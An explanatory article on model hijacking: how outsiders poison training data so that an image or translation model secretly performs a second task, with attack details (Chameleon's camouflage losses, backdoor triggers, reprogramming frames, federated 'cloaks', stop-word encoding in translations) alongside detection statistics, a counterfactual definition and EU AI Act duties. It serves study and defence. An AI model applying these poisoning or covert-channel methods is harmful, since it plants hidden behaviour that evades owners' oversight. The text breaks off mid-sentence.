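# Detecting whether a classifier has been secretly trained for a second task

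## Classifiers, their training data and what an owner can see

Model hijacking is an attack in which an outsider teaches a classifier a second task by adding examples to its training data, while the classifier still does the job its owner built it for. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021) introduced and named the attack. In one of the paper's experiments, a model that sorts photographs of animals and vehicles also learned to read handwritten digits, provided that the adversary first disguised each digit as a photograph. Accuracy on the original task fell by only half a percentage point, so the model owner would have learned little from ordinary testing. The model owner is the person or organisation that trains the classifier, or has someone train it, and is responsible for its use. Whether the owner can detect the second task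 some other way depends on what a classifier computes, where its training data came from and how much of the system the owner can inspect.

### From a picture to a label

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A neural network that classifies images receives each image as a grid of numbers, with three colour values per pixel, and passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers, using adjustable values called weights.

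Internal features are the numbers that a classifier's hidden layers compute between the picture and the answer. In ResNet-18, the network that Salem and colleagues attacked in most of their experiments, the last hidden layer produces 512 of them for every picture. Two photographs of frogs on different backgrounds may have almost no pixels in common and still have similar features in that layer.

A final layer turns the features into ten logits, one raw score per class. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into probabilities:

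$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a picture gets a logit of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The probabilities are then about 84% for cat, 11% for dog and 0.6% for each of the rest, and the classifier's label is "cat". Many services return only that label, but an investigator would usually like the logits and probabilities too.

Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, which the training software computes for each labelled example. The loss is typically $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. The picture above has a loss of 0.17 with the label "cat" and 5.2 with the label "truck". The software adjusts the weights a little to reduce the average loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. The formula doesn't depend on whether a label is true or who supplied the example,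 so planted pictures affect the weights in the same way as legitimate ones, and a large network can often fit both.

### How outsiders' examples get in

Few owners collect all their own training data. In *How attackers can hijack machine learning models* (2022), a plain-language account from CISPA, the German research centre where he did the work, Salem explains that training data is hard to come by and a model may need millions of examples, so several parties increasingly pool their data.

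An attacker can introduce a second task through a dataset that the owner scrapes from the web, buys or downloads. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025) includes internet data among the training material that attackers can manipulate. *Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer variant that uses a "distilled" dataset, a small synthetic set that stands in for a much larger one. Some owners save time by adapting a ready-made model with such a set, and an adversary can publish one on an open platform with the second task already embedded in it. The adversary doesn't need to know anything about the model that the owner will train.

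Users are another source of training data when an owner retrains a model on material that arrives after deployment. Spammers write part of the training set for any spam filter that learns from incoming mail. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms, and 2008, against spam classifiers.

In federated learning, many parties train one model without pooling their data. Each participant trains on its own examples and sends the resulting weight changes to a central server, which combines them. Salem and colleagues name federated learning as a concrete setting for hijacking. This setting is awkward for the owner, who receives the updates but never the examples behind them.

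Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by inserting or altering training examples. Salem and colleagues reserve the term for attacks meant to lower accuracy, but NIST defines it more broadly, by what the adversary controls, so its definition also covers hijacking. The best-studied kind of poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, an adversary might put a small white square in the corner of some training pictures and label all of them "airplane". If the attack works, the trained model labels ordinary pictures correctly but labels any picture with the white square "airplane".

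Salem and colleagues regard the backdoor as a special case of hijacking in which the second task always has the same answer. In a backdoor attack, every malicious query carries the same mark, which an owner can search for. Their hijacking attack, by contrast, spreads its answers over many classes and, they argue, leaves no feature that all the disguised pictures share, although they concede that the disguise leaves visible artefacts.

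The poison rate is the share of the training set that the adversary supplied. Poison rates for hijacking have been high. Salem and colleagues needed 10,000 planted examples, a poison rate of 17%, to teach a CIFAR-10 classifier to read digits. For a harder second task, sorting faces by attributes such as smiling and heavy make-up, 20,000 examples (28%) gave 63.2% accuracy on that task, and 40,000 gave 73.7%. For generative models, Vassilev reports in slides published by NIST that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can induce failures. A model has to learn much less to fail on cue than to perform a whole new classification task.

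A high poison rate doesn't require many examples. Shi and colleagues report that fifty synthetic images per class were enough. In their setting, the owner adapts the model on only the adversary's very small dataset, so the poison rate is 100% and the dataset has no honest examples to compare with the planted ones.

### Four levels of access

What an owner can check depends on what the owner holds. Four positions cover most cases:

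- Queries only. The owner can send inputs and read the answers, as a company does when it rents a classifier from a cloud provider. The answer may be a bare label or may include the probabilities. If the company runs the public service itself, it can also log what strangers send.
- Weights. The owner has the model file, and so can compute logits and internal features for any input or search for inputs that produce a chosen output. Anyone who downloads a finished model is in this position. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, offer a detector for it: they look for a foreign class that a poisoner has hidden inside a legitimate one, without any access to the training set.
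- Weights and training data. The owner can run every training example through the model and pick out those whose features or labels do not fit.
- Control of retraining. The owner can remove suspect examples, train again and compare the two models, or go back to an earlier version. For models that learn one task after another, *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) proposes a poison check after each task and a rollback of the weights when the check finds something.

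In practice, owners do not always gain these kinds of access in order. The organiser of a federated project has the weights and decides when to retrain, but never sees the training examples. A firm that trained its own model may have since deleted the data but kept the weights.

NIST uses similar terms for attackers. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing and works through queries, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. The hijacker in Salem and colleagues' account is close to black-box, since the attack requires no knowledge of the target model, only a way to add examples to its training set. The owner may therefore know far more about the model than the attacker does, but does not know what the second task is. Even guessing the task correctly would not show that the classifier was secretly trained for it, because some classifiers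 can perform a second task that nobody trained them to do.

### What an alarm is worth

The detection rate is the share of hijacked models (or poisoned examples) that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean ones that it flags. Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold chosen by the owner. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

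Even a good pair of numbers can mislead when the thing sought is rare. Assume that 1 model in 1,000 is hijacked, and that a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. An auditor runs it on 100,000 models. Of the 100 hijacked models it flags 95. Of the 99,900 clean models it flags 4,995. That makes 5,090 alarms, of which 95 are real, or about 2%. In general, with a share $h$ of hijacked models, a detection rate $d$ and a false positive rate $f$,

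$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{d\,h}{d\,h + f\,(1-h)}$$

For half the alarms to be true in this example, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. If the auditor instead adds a second test of the same quality and counts only the models that fail both, about 27% of the alarms are true. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, which is doubtful when both tests examine the same features.

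A clean result is stronger evidence here. Only 5 of the 94,910 models that pass are hijacked, about 1 in 19,000. This is reassuring only if the 95% detection rate holds for the attack the owner faces, and an adversary who knows the detector will try to lower that rate.

The share of alarms that are true can be higher when the owner tests training examples instead of whole models. If an attacker adds 10,000 planted pictures to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, a detector with the same two rates (95% of planted pictures caught, 5% of clean ones wrongly flagged) flags 9,500 planted pictures and 2,500 clean ones, so nearly four alarms in five are true. If the attacker adds only 50, the detector flags about 48 of them and the same 2,500 clean ones, and the share of true alarms drops back to about 2%. High poison rates therefore help the defender, which is a reason to watch whether newer attacks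 need fewer planted examples.

### What the owner stands to lose

Researchers describe two harms. One is that the owner appears responsible when their publicly available model is used to provide an illegal or unethical service. Salem and colleagues give the examples of an innocuous image classifier being used to recognise faces in pornographic films or to guess people's sexuality from their facial attributes.

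The other harm is parasitic computing, in which the adversary runs an application on the owner's hardware without paying. Salem and colleagues cite Google's European prices at the time for hosting a model, $0.11 to $2.44 an hour, or roughly $960 to $21,000 for a year of continuous running. That is a modest return for an adversary who must first prepare thousands of disguised examples and get them into someone else's training set. The first harm looks like the stronger motive, at least for classifiers of this size. Shi and colleagues repeat both concerns five years later. Both papers describe the harms as hypothetical scenarios, not recorded incidents.

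Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities (European Commission, *Article 15*).

The measures must include, "where appropriate", steps to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning. Hijacking fits the description well, since it alters a system's use and may leave its performance intact. The article sets no detection rate or false positive rate that an owner must meet. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

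The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, credit assessment, biometrics and law enforcement, while Annex I covers medical devices, toys and lifts. An ordinary photo sorter falls under neither. The duty applies to high-risk systems already on the market when it starts only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Neither the amended rule nor the recital that explains it mentions retraining on new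 data, which is how poisoned data would reach a system already in service.

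## When a model counts as secretly trained for a second task

Untouched models can perform a surprising range of tasks, so a model's ability to perform a second task doesn't show that someone secretly trained it to. Published definitions still come close to using ability as the test. Salem and colleagues start from the intuition that a hijack has succeeded once an adversary can use the trained model for a task of their own. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, call a model backdoored if it "supports another, adversarial task". These loose definitions cause no problems in either paper, because the researchers had tampered with the models themselves, but the owner of a suspect model doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with it.

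### What untouched models can already do

Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), in *SnatchML*, trained models on clean data to recognise six emotions in photographs of faces, and then used them to identify the people. Their method needs at least one reference image of each person. The attacker runs the reference images through the model and records the logits or the internal features, does the same with a new photograph, and picks the reference whose numbers lie closest:

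$$\hat{y}(x) = \ell_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \; \delta\big(\zeta(x_i), \zeta(x)\big)$$

Here $\zeta$ is the logits or features, $\delta$ is a distance, and $\ell_i$ is the name for reference image $x_i$. The attacker does no training and does not change the model or the photograph.

With a small convolutional network, the first guess was right over 40% of the time among 85 people, against about 1% by chance. Models freely trained on both tasks reached up to 98%. The 40% is probably the high end, since a later table in the same paper lists 30% with logits and 33% with features for the same design and task. The emotion model's training data included other photographs of these 85 people, which may have helped. But the method also worked on people who weren't in that data. Among 40 people from the Olivetti faces collection, the small network's first guess was right over 60% of the time,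 though the later table lists 32% with logits and 56% with features.

The other scenarios gave mixed results. The table shows some of those where Ghorbel and colleagues also report a model trained on both tasks.

| Original task | Second task | Chance | Clean model | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Identify 85 people | 1% | over 40% | up to 98% |
| Age | Ethnicity (5 groups) | 20% | 40% | 75% |
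| Age | Gender | 50% | 62% | 88% |
| Ethnicity | Age (6 groups) | 17% | 44% | 68% |
| Normal or abnormal heartbeat | Type of heartbeat (5) | 20% | 79% | up to 98% |

A model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays could also tell viral from bacterial infections 76% to 78% of the time. A model that classifies heartbeats identified which of 90 people a heartbeat came from on the first guess 30% of the time. The two tasks can also be unrelated. A network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, classified handwritten digits with 93% accuracy. Heartbeat classifiers recognised spoken digits 23% to 26% of the time, against 10% by chance.

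Ghorbel and colleagues' main explanation is spare capacity. A network usually has more weights than its original task needs, and the extra weights may pick up details the task doesn't require. For example, when the researchers queried an emotion model with a photograph of someone wearing glasses, most of the closest matches wore glasses too. They also varied the width of the networks from 0.25 to 2.5 times normal. Widening the small network raised its identification accuracy by about 13% before the gain levelled off, but another design, ResNet-9, gained only about 2% on the same task.

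Spare capacity doesn't explain the unrelated tasks well, so Ghorbel and colleagues suggest random projection for these. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random linear projection can map a set of points from a high-dimensional space into a much smaller one and, with high probability, roughly preserve the distances between them. If a network behaves similarly, two similar pictures would stay close together after passing through it, whatever it was trained for. Ghorbel and colleagues concede that the lemma can't rigorously explain what a non-linear network does.

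The most telling experiment used an untrained network with random weights. It identified people in the emotion dataset 67% of the time from features and 47% from logits. (The column headings in the results table read "Trained on CK+", the name of the emotion dataset, but the caption and the text describe random weights.) If the caption is right, the untrained network did at least as well as the trained ones, so a model can support face identification without any training, and much of the extra ability comes from the pictures and the matching step.

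### Trying to remove the ability

An owner might try to avoid the problem by building models that can do only their original task. Ghorbel and colleagues tried two ways to do this.

One was compression, for which they tested 14 reduced widths, from a tenth to three quarters of the original, and kept the one that best balanced size and performance on the original task. Cutting ResNet-9 to a tenth of its width barely affected emotion recognition (93.7% before, 93.5% after), while identification of the Olivetti faces fell from 23% to 14% with logits and from 48% to 36% with features. On X-rays, accuracy in identifying the type of pneumonia fell from 76% to 54% with logits, close to guessing, but only from 79% to 76% with features. For the 85 people in the emotion dataset, identification from features did not fall at all. Compression seems to help mostly against someone who sees only the logits.

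The other countermeasure, meta-unlearning, requires the designer to name the unwanted task in advance. Each round of training takes a step that lowers the loss on the original task, then one that raises the loss on the unwanted task. For the small emotion model, this reduced the accuracy of identity extraction from 84% to 12% when the attacker trained a separate network, but the simpler matching method's accuracy rose from 29% to 33%. The model's accuracy on emotions dropped from 94% to 67%. Gender classifiers lost 12 to 22 percentage points of accuracy on their original task, and the matching method still recovered ethnicity about as well as before. One pneumonia model kept its original accuracy but didn't become any harder to exploit.

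Nobody has shown how to reduce these abilities to chance level without unacceptable trade-offs, so a definition of secret training has to allow for them.

### A counterfactual definition

The useful comparison is with the model the owner would have had if nobody had interfered. On this view, a model counts as secretly trained for a second task if two conditions hold:

- Its second-task accuracy exceeds what clean models of the same design reach.
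- Data that someone inserted without the owner's knowledge caused the excess.

To make this precise, let $T(D, r)$ be the model that a training procedure $T$ produces from dataset $D$ with random seed $r$, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Let $P$ be the inserted examples, $C$ an equal number of ordinary ones, and $a_2(M)$ the second-task accuracy of model $M$. The effect of the inserted data is the average difference

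$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_r\big[a_2(T(D \cup P, r))\big] - \mathbb{E}_r\big[a_2(T(D \cup C, r))\big]$$

Replacing the inserted examples with ordinary ones keeps the two training sets the same size. In the emotion example, a model that reaches 98% has an excess of roughly 58 points over a clean model at 40%. Measured from chance, the excess would be 97 points, and even the clean model would appear secretly trained, with an excess of 39 points.

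The method of querying must be the same on both sides. An attacker who sees only the label can't make full use of the matching method, because six emotion labels can separate at most six people. Accuracy among 85 equally common faces therefore could not exceed about 7%. The disguise on the queries matters too. Salem and colleagues require that a hijacked model classify disguised examples correctly but undisguised ones almost at random. An owner who tested such a model with plain handwritten digits might find no excess, even though the adversary gets above 99% accuracy with the right disguise.

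Salem and colleagues also require that accuracy on the original task not drop and that the planted examples look like the owner's own. A hijack must meet these conditions to stay hidden, but they don't belong in the definition, because one that lowers accuracy on the original task by ten points is still a hijack.

The definition requires clean models for comparison, and these must closely match the suspect in both architecture and original training data. On the Olivetti faces, matching by features gave 56% with the small convolutional network and under 8% with MobileNet, a compact design, though both had learned the same emotion task. A clean MobileNet reads digits with 86% accuracy if it was trained on ImageNet and 58% if it was trained on CIFAR-10. An owner who compared the first with the second would find an excess of 28 points even though neither model had been poisoned.

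The number of comparison models limits how low the false positive rate can go. Suppose the owner trains $n$ clean models with different seeds and raises an alarm if the suspect scores higher than all of them. If the suspect is in fact clean, each of the $n+1$ models is equally likely to have the top score (ignoring ties), so the false positive rate is

$$f = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

A false-alarm rate of 5% requires 19 clean models. A rate of 0.1% requires 999. At that rate, half the alarms were true in the earlier example, where 1 model in 1,000 was hijacked. An owner can use fewer clean models by assuming that their scores follow a known distribution, but the result is then only as reliable as that assumption.

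The owner rarely knows the second task, so they usually can't measure $a_2$. Detectors instead look for something that tends to accompany a second task, such as an odd cluster in the internal features. Clean models have odd clusters too, so detectors still have to compare the model with clean ones.

An owner who controls retraining can also directly test whether the suspect examples caused the excess, by removing them, retraining several times and checking whether it disappears. This shows what effect the examples had, but not who supplied them or why. Intent is sometimes easy to infer. For example, thousands of digits whose labels consistently match particular animals and vehicles are hard to explain innocently.

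### One-answer backdoors and plain sabotage

In one of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, an ImageNet classifier labels pictures containing a certain nine-pixel pattern as "hen". A clean model gives these pictures that label 0% of the time and the backdoored model 99%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures stays at 65.3%. This 99-point excess meets the numerical condition. But the adversary learns nothing about the pictures from a model that gives them all the same answer. It seems better to keep calling this a backdoor and reserve "second task" for cases with at least two possible answers.

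Such training usually leaves plenty of evidence. The weights respond to a tiny pattern that clean models ignore and, if the adversary used data poisoning, the planted training examples contain it too. The pattern's size matters because, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out, one can compute a large patch that forces a chosen label for any image classifier. A large patch that produced "hen" would therefore show little or no excess over clean models.

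Data poisoning that only lowers accuracy does not meet the definition, although it may leave even clearer traces. If someone adds thousands of wrongly labelled pictures to the training data, the owner can find the bad labels and will probably notice the drop in test accuracy, but the model has not learned another task that anyone wanted it to perform. A detector that flags these pictures has correctly identified poisoning, but the owner would be wrong to treat the result as evidence of a second task.

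The definition has to be limited to tasks whose correct answers don't depend on the model under test. Otherwise, "making the mistakes that the poisoned model makes" could count as a task, and the poisoned model would score 100% on it. Reading digits meets this requirement, because a handwritten 7 is a 7 whatever any classifier outputs.

### Attacks that change only the queries

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, made ImageNet classifiers perform new tasks without changing their weights. They placed a small picture in the middle of a large frame and adjusted the frame's pixels until the classifier's labels, translated by a fixed code, gave the right answers for the new task. When the task was counting squares, "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. The same frame then worked for every new picture.

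Six classifiers counted squares with 98% to almost 100% accuracy. With other frames, they read handwritten digits with 95% to 98% accuracy and classified CIFAR-10 pictures with 59% to 69% accuracy. Scrambling the pixels of the digits made almost no difference, so the attack doesn't depend on the new pictures resembling the ones the classifiers were trained on.

Nobody interfered with the training of these classifiers, so it left nothing to detect. A careless comparison with clean models could still produce a false alarm. The attacker optimises the frame for one network, and it may work less well on others of the same design, which would make the target appear to have an excess. A fair comparison requires optimising a separate frame for each clean model, with the same effort. Elsayed and colleagues made a separate frame for each of their six networks and were able to reprogram all six.

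They also tried networks with random weights. Five of the six reached only 10% to 45% on digits (the sixth reached 93%), and they concluded that the original task matters. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, found that the low scores were largely due to set-up. With suitable starting values for the batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network, all six untrained designs they tested came fairly close to the results for trained ones.

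They also proved a version of this for a simple network with $k$ hidden units and random weights:

$$N(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j \max(0,\, w_j \cdot x)$$

The new task is to tell apart two opposite patterns of plus and minus values after noise has flipped some of them. Some hidden units push the output towards the right answer and others towards the wrong one. Adding a fixed vector $p$ to every input shifts the input of unit $j$ by $w_j \cdot p$. If the network has no more hidden units than input dimensions, one can choose $p$ so that the shift is zero for the helpful units and strongly negative for the unhelpful ones, which reduces their contribution. Under mild conditions on the difficulty of the task, the expected accuracy comes arbitrarily close to 100% as the input dimension grows. Englert and Lazić also prove that training on certain well-separated data can push the accuracy of any such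 reprogramming down towards chance. Ordinary training can therefore raise or lower a model's susceptibility to reprogramming, which is another reason to compare a suspect model with clean models trained for the same original task.

Reprogramming can be detected only from the queries. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) noted that nobody had yet proposed a defence against attackers who can only send queries. It tested a defence borrowed from work on evasion attacks, which alter an input to get a wrong answer.

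HijackFL is harder to classify. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) present it in *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* as the first hijacking attack on the shared model in federated learning. The adversary joins as a participant but submits only honestly trained updates. Participating gives the adversary a copy of the model, which is enough to compute a "cloak" for each class of the second task. A cloak is a pattern of pixels that, when blended into a picture of that class, gives the picture features like those of a chosen class from the original task. To classify a new digit, the adversary submits it to the model once with each cloak and takes the most confident answer.

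Cloaks that the adversary computed in round 150 of 200 still worked on the finished model. With CIFAR-10 as the original task, accuracy on nine digit classes was 92.75%. Original-task accuracy was 88.03%, the same as a clean model's, because the finished model is a clean model. HijackFL is therefore not secret training under the counterfactual definition, and Li and colleagues call detection during training impossible. The owner may face the same liability as with a real hijack but needs a different remedy. Removing data and retraining would not help, because the adversary could compute new cloaks for the new model.

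Li and colleagues tested two defences on the queries. One looks for the pattern that a full set of cloaked copies leaves in the features. It cut the attack's success rate to about 12%, but an adversary can evade it by spreading the copies out over time. The other compares the model's answers before and after simplifying the picture. With a strict threshold, it also cut the attack's success rate to about 12%, but it reduced original-task accuracy from 88% to 57%. A lenient threshold preserved most of the original accuracy but left the attack's success rate at 89%.

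One case in the same experiments falls just short of the definition. Li and colleagues had an adversary submit poisoned updates in round 150. The model's original-task accuracy visibly dipped in that round, then recovered as honest updates diluted the poisoned ones. By round 200, second-task accuracy was between 5% and 22%. This was only an attempted hijack, because the adversary inserted data but little or none of its effect survived. The best evidence of the attempt is in the server's records of round 150, not in the finished model.

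### A face counter that identifies people

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also built a model that counts the faces in a photograph. When a particular pixel is switched off, the model's output instead indicates which of four chosen people is present, if any. Its accuracy at identifying them was 62%, compared with 4% for the clean model, while accuracy at counting fell only from 87.3% to 86.9%. Uniform guessing among the five possible outputs would give 20%, but chance is again the wrong baseline because a clean model continues to count faces, and its counts seldom match the code for the right person.

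In a related experiment, a model that reads two-digit numbers learned to add the digits with 95% accuracy when a trigger was present. The clean model scored about 10% without having learned to add, because a number like 07 equals the sum of its digits.

The excess in the face counter is large and the trigger leads to several different answers, so the model counts as secretly trained for a second task. An owner who searched the training data would find no sign of this, because the attack is in the code that computes the loss. During training, that code makes altered copies of the owner's pictures, gives them new labels and adds their loss to the ordinary one. The definition should still count these copies as inserted data, even though they exist only in memory and the attack isn't model hijacking in the usual sense.

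The second task leaves other traces, including the malicious code, which a reviewer can find by reading it. The finished weights also contain the second task, but it may be hard to detect there. For the "hen" backdoor, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added another loss term that hid the backdoor from two kinds of detector and lowered accuracy on the original task by 0.3 and 0.9 points. The extra computation also takes time and memory, but an owner can notice this only by knowing how much a normal run should use. As a more reliable check, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose that an expert verify and sign the computational graph, the record of operations that leads to the loss, and that the training software compare each step with the signed version.

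The attack also undermines the comparison with clean models. If the owner retrains on the same clean pictures with the same compromised code, the new models will contain the backdoor too. They will identify the four people about as well as the suspect does, so the excess will disappear. The comparison models are clean only if the attacker could not have tampered with their data or their training code.

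## How poisoned examples teach a classifier a second task

An attacker who can only add training examples, not change the training code, has to teach the second task through labelled pictures and read the answers from the owner's labels. Salem and colleagues' Chameleon attack does both, and later attacks have reused much of its design.

### A handwritten 7 in an object classifier

Suppose an owner is training a classifier to recognize the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, and an adversary wants it to read handwritten digits as well. The adversary first assigns an object label to each digit. Salem and colleagues matched the two lists in order, so "airplane" stands for 0, "automobile" for 1 and "horse" for 7. Any other pairing would work, as long as the adversary uses it consistently.

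A plain 7 with the label "horse" would look out of place among photographs, so the adversary disguises it. This takes a stock of cover pictures that resemble the owner's data and a separate network, the Camouflager, that merges each digit with a cover. The Camouflager has two encoders. One turns the cover $x_o$ into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for the digit $x_h$. A decoder takes both lists, joined end to end, and produces a new picture $x_c$, the camouflaged example:

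$$x_c = \mathrm{Dec}\big(E_o(x_o) \,\|\, E_h(x_h)\big)$$

The adversary trains all three parts together by reducing the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{Chameleon}} = \underbrace{\|x_c - x_o\|_1}_{\text{visual loss}} + \underbrace{\|F(x_c) - F(x_h)\|_1}_{\text{semantic loss}}$$

The visual loss adds up the absolute differences between the new picture's pixels and the cover's. The semantic loss compares the new picture with the digit in the same way, but uses internal features from a ready-made classifier $F$ instead of pixels. Both losses are needed because the Camouflager could minimise the visual loss alone by copying the cover, or the semantic loss alone by returning the digit undisguised. Minimising their sum gives a picture that looks roughly like the cover but has features close to the digit's.

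Salem and colleagues took $F$ from MobileNetV2, because the adversary has no access to the owner's ResNet-18. The attack therefore relies on one network extracting details that also affect another network's output. It also worked against two other designs, GoogLeNet and VGG16, with over 99% accuracy on digits. The choice of $F$ matters, however, since accuracy on digits was only 80.7% when they replaced MobileNetV2 with MnasNet, a faster network.

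Now suppose the Camouflager merges the 7 with a photograph of a frog. The result looks like a frog with some odd artefacts, and the adversary labels it "horse". Early in training, the owner's model might give "horse" a probability of 1% for this picture, which means a loss of $-\ln 0.01 = 4.6$. Classifying every frog as a horse would reduce this loss but raise the loss on correctly labelled frogs. The model can reduce both losses by responding to the faint traces of the 7, which also appear in thousands of other images labelled "horse", where the adversary has disguised 7s as trucks, cats and ships.

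To use the trained model, the adversary merges a new image of a 7 with any cover image, submits the result, receives the label "horse" and translates it back to 7. Every query has to go through the Camouflager because the hijacked model classified plain digits correctly only about 10% of the time, the same as guessing.

This procedure leaves two traces that Salem and colleagues did not measure: pictures that look mislabelled and covers that repeat. The Camouflager trains on random pairs of digits and covers. If the adversary also chooses covers at random for the planted pictures, the cover's real class will match the label only about one time in ten, so most of these pictures will look mislabelled to anyone who checks them. In the main experiments, 40,000 digits shared about 1,000 covers, so each cover appeared about 40 times on average, with up to ten different labels.

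### How much one label can carry

A classifier that returns only a label gives the adversary one of $K$ possible replies. One reply can carry at most

$$\log_2 K \text{ bits}, \qquad \log_2 10 \approx 3.32 \text{ bits}$$

Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes about 3.32 bits, which is the most a ten-class model can convey when it returns one label per query. Identifying one of 26 equally common letters takes about 4.70 bits, which is too much for one query.

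Accuracy has a ceiling too, as with the six emotion labels and 85 faces. If the second task has $M$ equally common classes and $M$ is larger than $K$, then

$$\text{second-task accuracy} \le \frac{K}{M}$$

A ten-class model can reach at most 38% accuracy on letters and 10% on a task with 100 classes, no matter how many examples the adversary plants.

Querying the model several times per input could in principle get round the limit on the number of classes, since two replies from a ten-class model have 100 possible combinations. But sending the same picture twice produces the same label twice. Salem and colleagues therefore tried grouping the second task's classes into clusters. The first reply gives the cluster, and the adversary then adds a coloured square specific to that cluster and submits the picture again to get the class. In their test on digits, accuracy fell below 30%. The coloured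 squares also give the owner a fixed mark to look for, much as in an ordinary backdoor.

One of the paper's results seems to conflict with this limit. Salem and colleagues also hijacked a model that sorts faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, into eight classes based on three yes-or-no attributes: heavy make-up, smiling and a slightly open mouth. Eight labels can represent only eight of the ten digits, so accuracy on digits should not exceed about 80%, but they report 99.5%. The network may have had extra outputs, or they may have left out two digits. They don't explain the discrepancy, so the CIFAR-10 result is safer to rely on.

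### Faces hidden among animals and vehicles

Digits are an easy second task because they look nothing like colour photographs. When Salem and colleagues used Chameleon to teach a CIFAR-10 model the eight-class face task, accuracy was 65.7%, 14.3 points lower than with undisguised faces. They suggest that faces contain more information than digits, and that the two collections of photographs are too similar, so a disguised face's features are hard to tell from those of its cover.

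Their second attack, Adverse Chameleon, adds a term that rewards distance from the cover's features:

$$L_{\text{Adverse}} = \|x_c - x_o\|_1 + \|F(x_c) - F(x_h)\|_1 - \|F(x_c) - F(x_o)\|_1$$

Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the features of the camouflaged example move away from those of the cover. The picture should still look like the cover to a person, but a network should respond to it differently. This raised accuracy on faces to 73.7%.

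The table gives the main results in per cent. "Undisguised" means that the adversary planted and queried with plain examples.

| Original task | Second task | Original-task accuracy, clean model | Original-task accuracy, hijacked model | Second-task accuracy, undisguised | Second-task accuracy, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Digits | 89.7 | 89.2 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| CelebA | Digits | 80.4 | 81.6 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
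| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 89.7 | 85.9 | 80.0 | 73.7 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 86.8 | 56.8 or 58.6 |

The published paper is inconsistent about the last two rows. One paragraph of the results gives 73.7% for CIFAR-10 pictures in a CelebA model, but the introduction, the conclusion and two later experiments give it for faces in a CIFAR-10 model, as in the table. The arithmetic also supports the table, since 65.7% plus the 14.3-point gap equals the 80.0% for undisguised faces. The other figure is 58.6% in the introduction and 56.8% in the results. Two digits were probably swapped, but the paper has no evidence to show which figure is correct.

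A clean model built for the face task reaches 80.4%, so an accuracy of 73.7% makes the second task usable. But adding the face task lowers original-task accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with half a point for digits. Salem and colleagues call the larger drop negligible, though an owner who has trained similar models before might disagree. In the CelebA models, original-task accuracy went up, which they attribute to a regularising effect, in which the extra data may keep the model from fitting its training set too closely. An owner therefore can't take an unexpected improvement as a sign that the data is clean.

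All four hijacks in the table used 40,000 planted examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 clean pictures, so its poison rate was about 44%. The digit task reached the same accuracy with only 10,000 planted examples (17%). The face task needed more, and its accuracy also depended on the number of covers. It rose from 44.7% with ten covers to 60.5% with 100 and 73.7% with 1,000, then fell to 65.8% with 10,000.

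An adversary can reuse a Camouflager on other models. Salem and colleagues took the two Camouflagers they had trained for CIFAR-10 and used them, unchanged, against a model for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Accuracy was 99.5% on digits and 76.3% on faces.

### Answers hidden in small words

*Two-in-One* (Si, Backes and colleagues, 2023) extended hijacking to models that write text. A translation model returns a sentence instead of a single label, which leaves far more room for a hidden answer. The paper's attack, Ditto, hides the second task's answer in the output's stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") without changing the input.

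Take an English-to-German translator that is also to judge whether a film review is positive or negative. The adversary translates each review with a public service such as Google Translate, then divides the 232 German stop words on a standard list into two sets of 116, one for each verdict. Next, the adversary edits each translation so that it contains more stop words from the right set. A masked language model, which predicts missing words from their context, suggests replacements and insertions that fit the sentence. In each round, the adversary keeps the version with the highest score:

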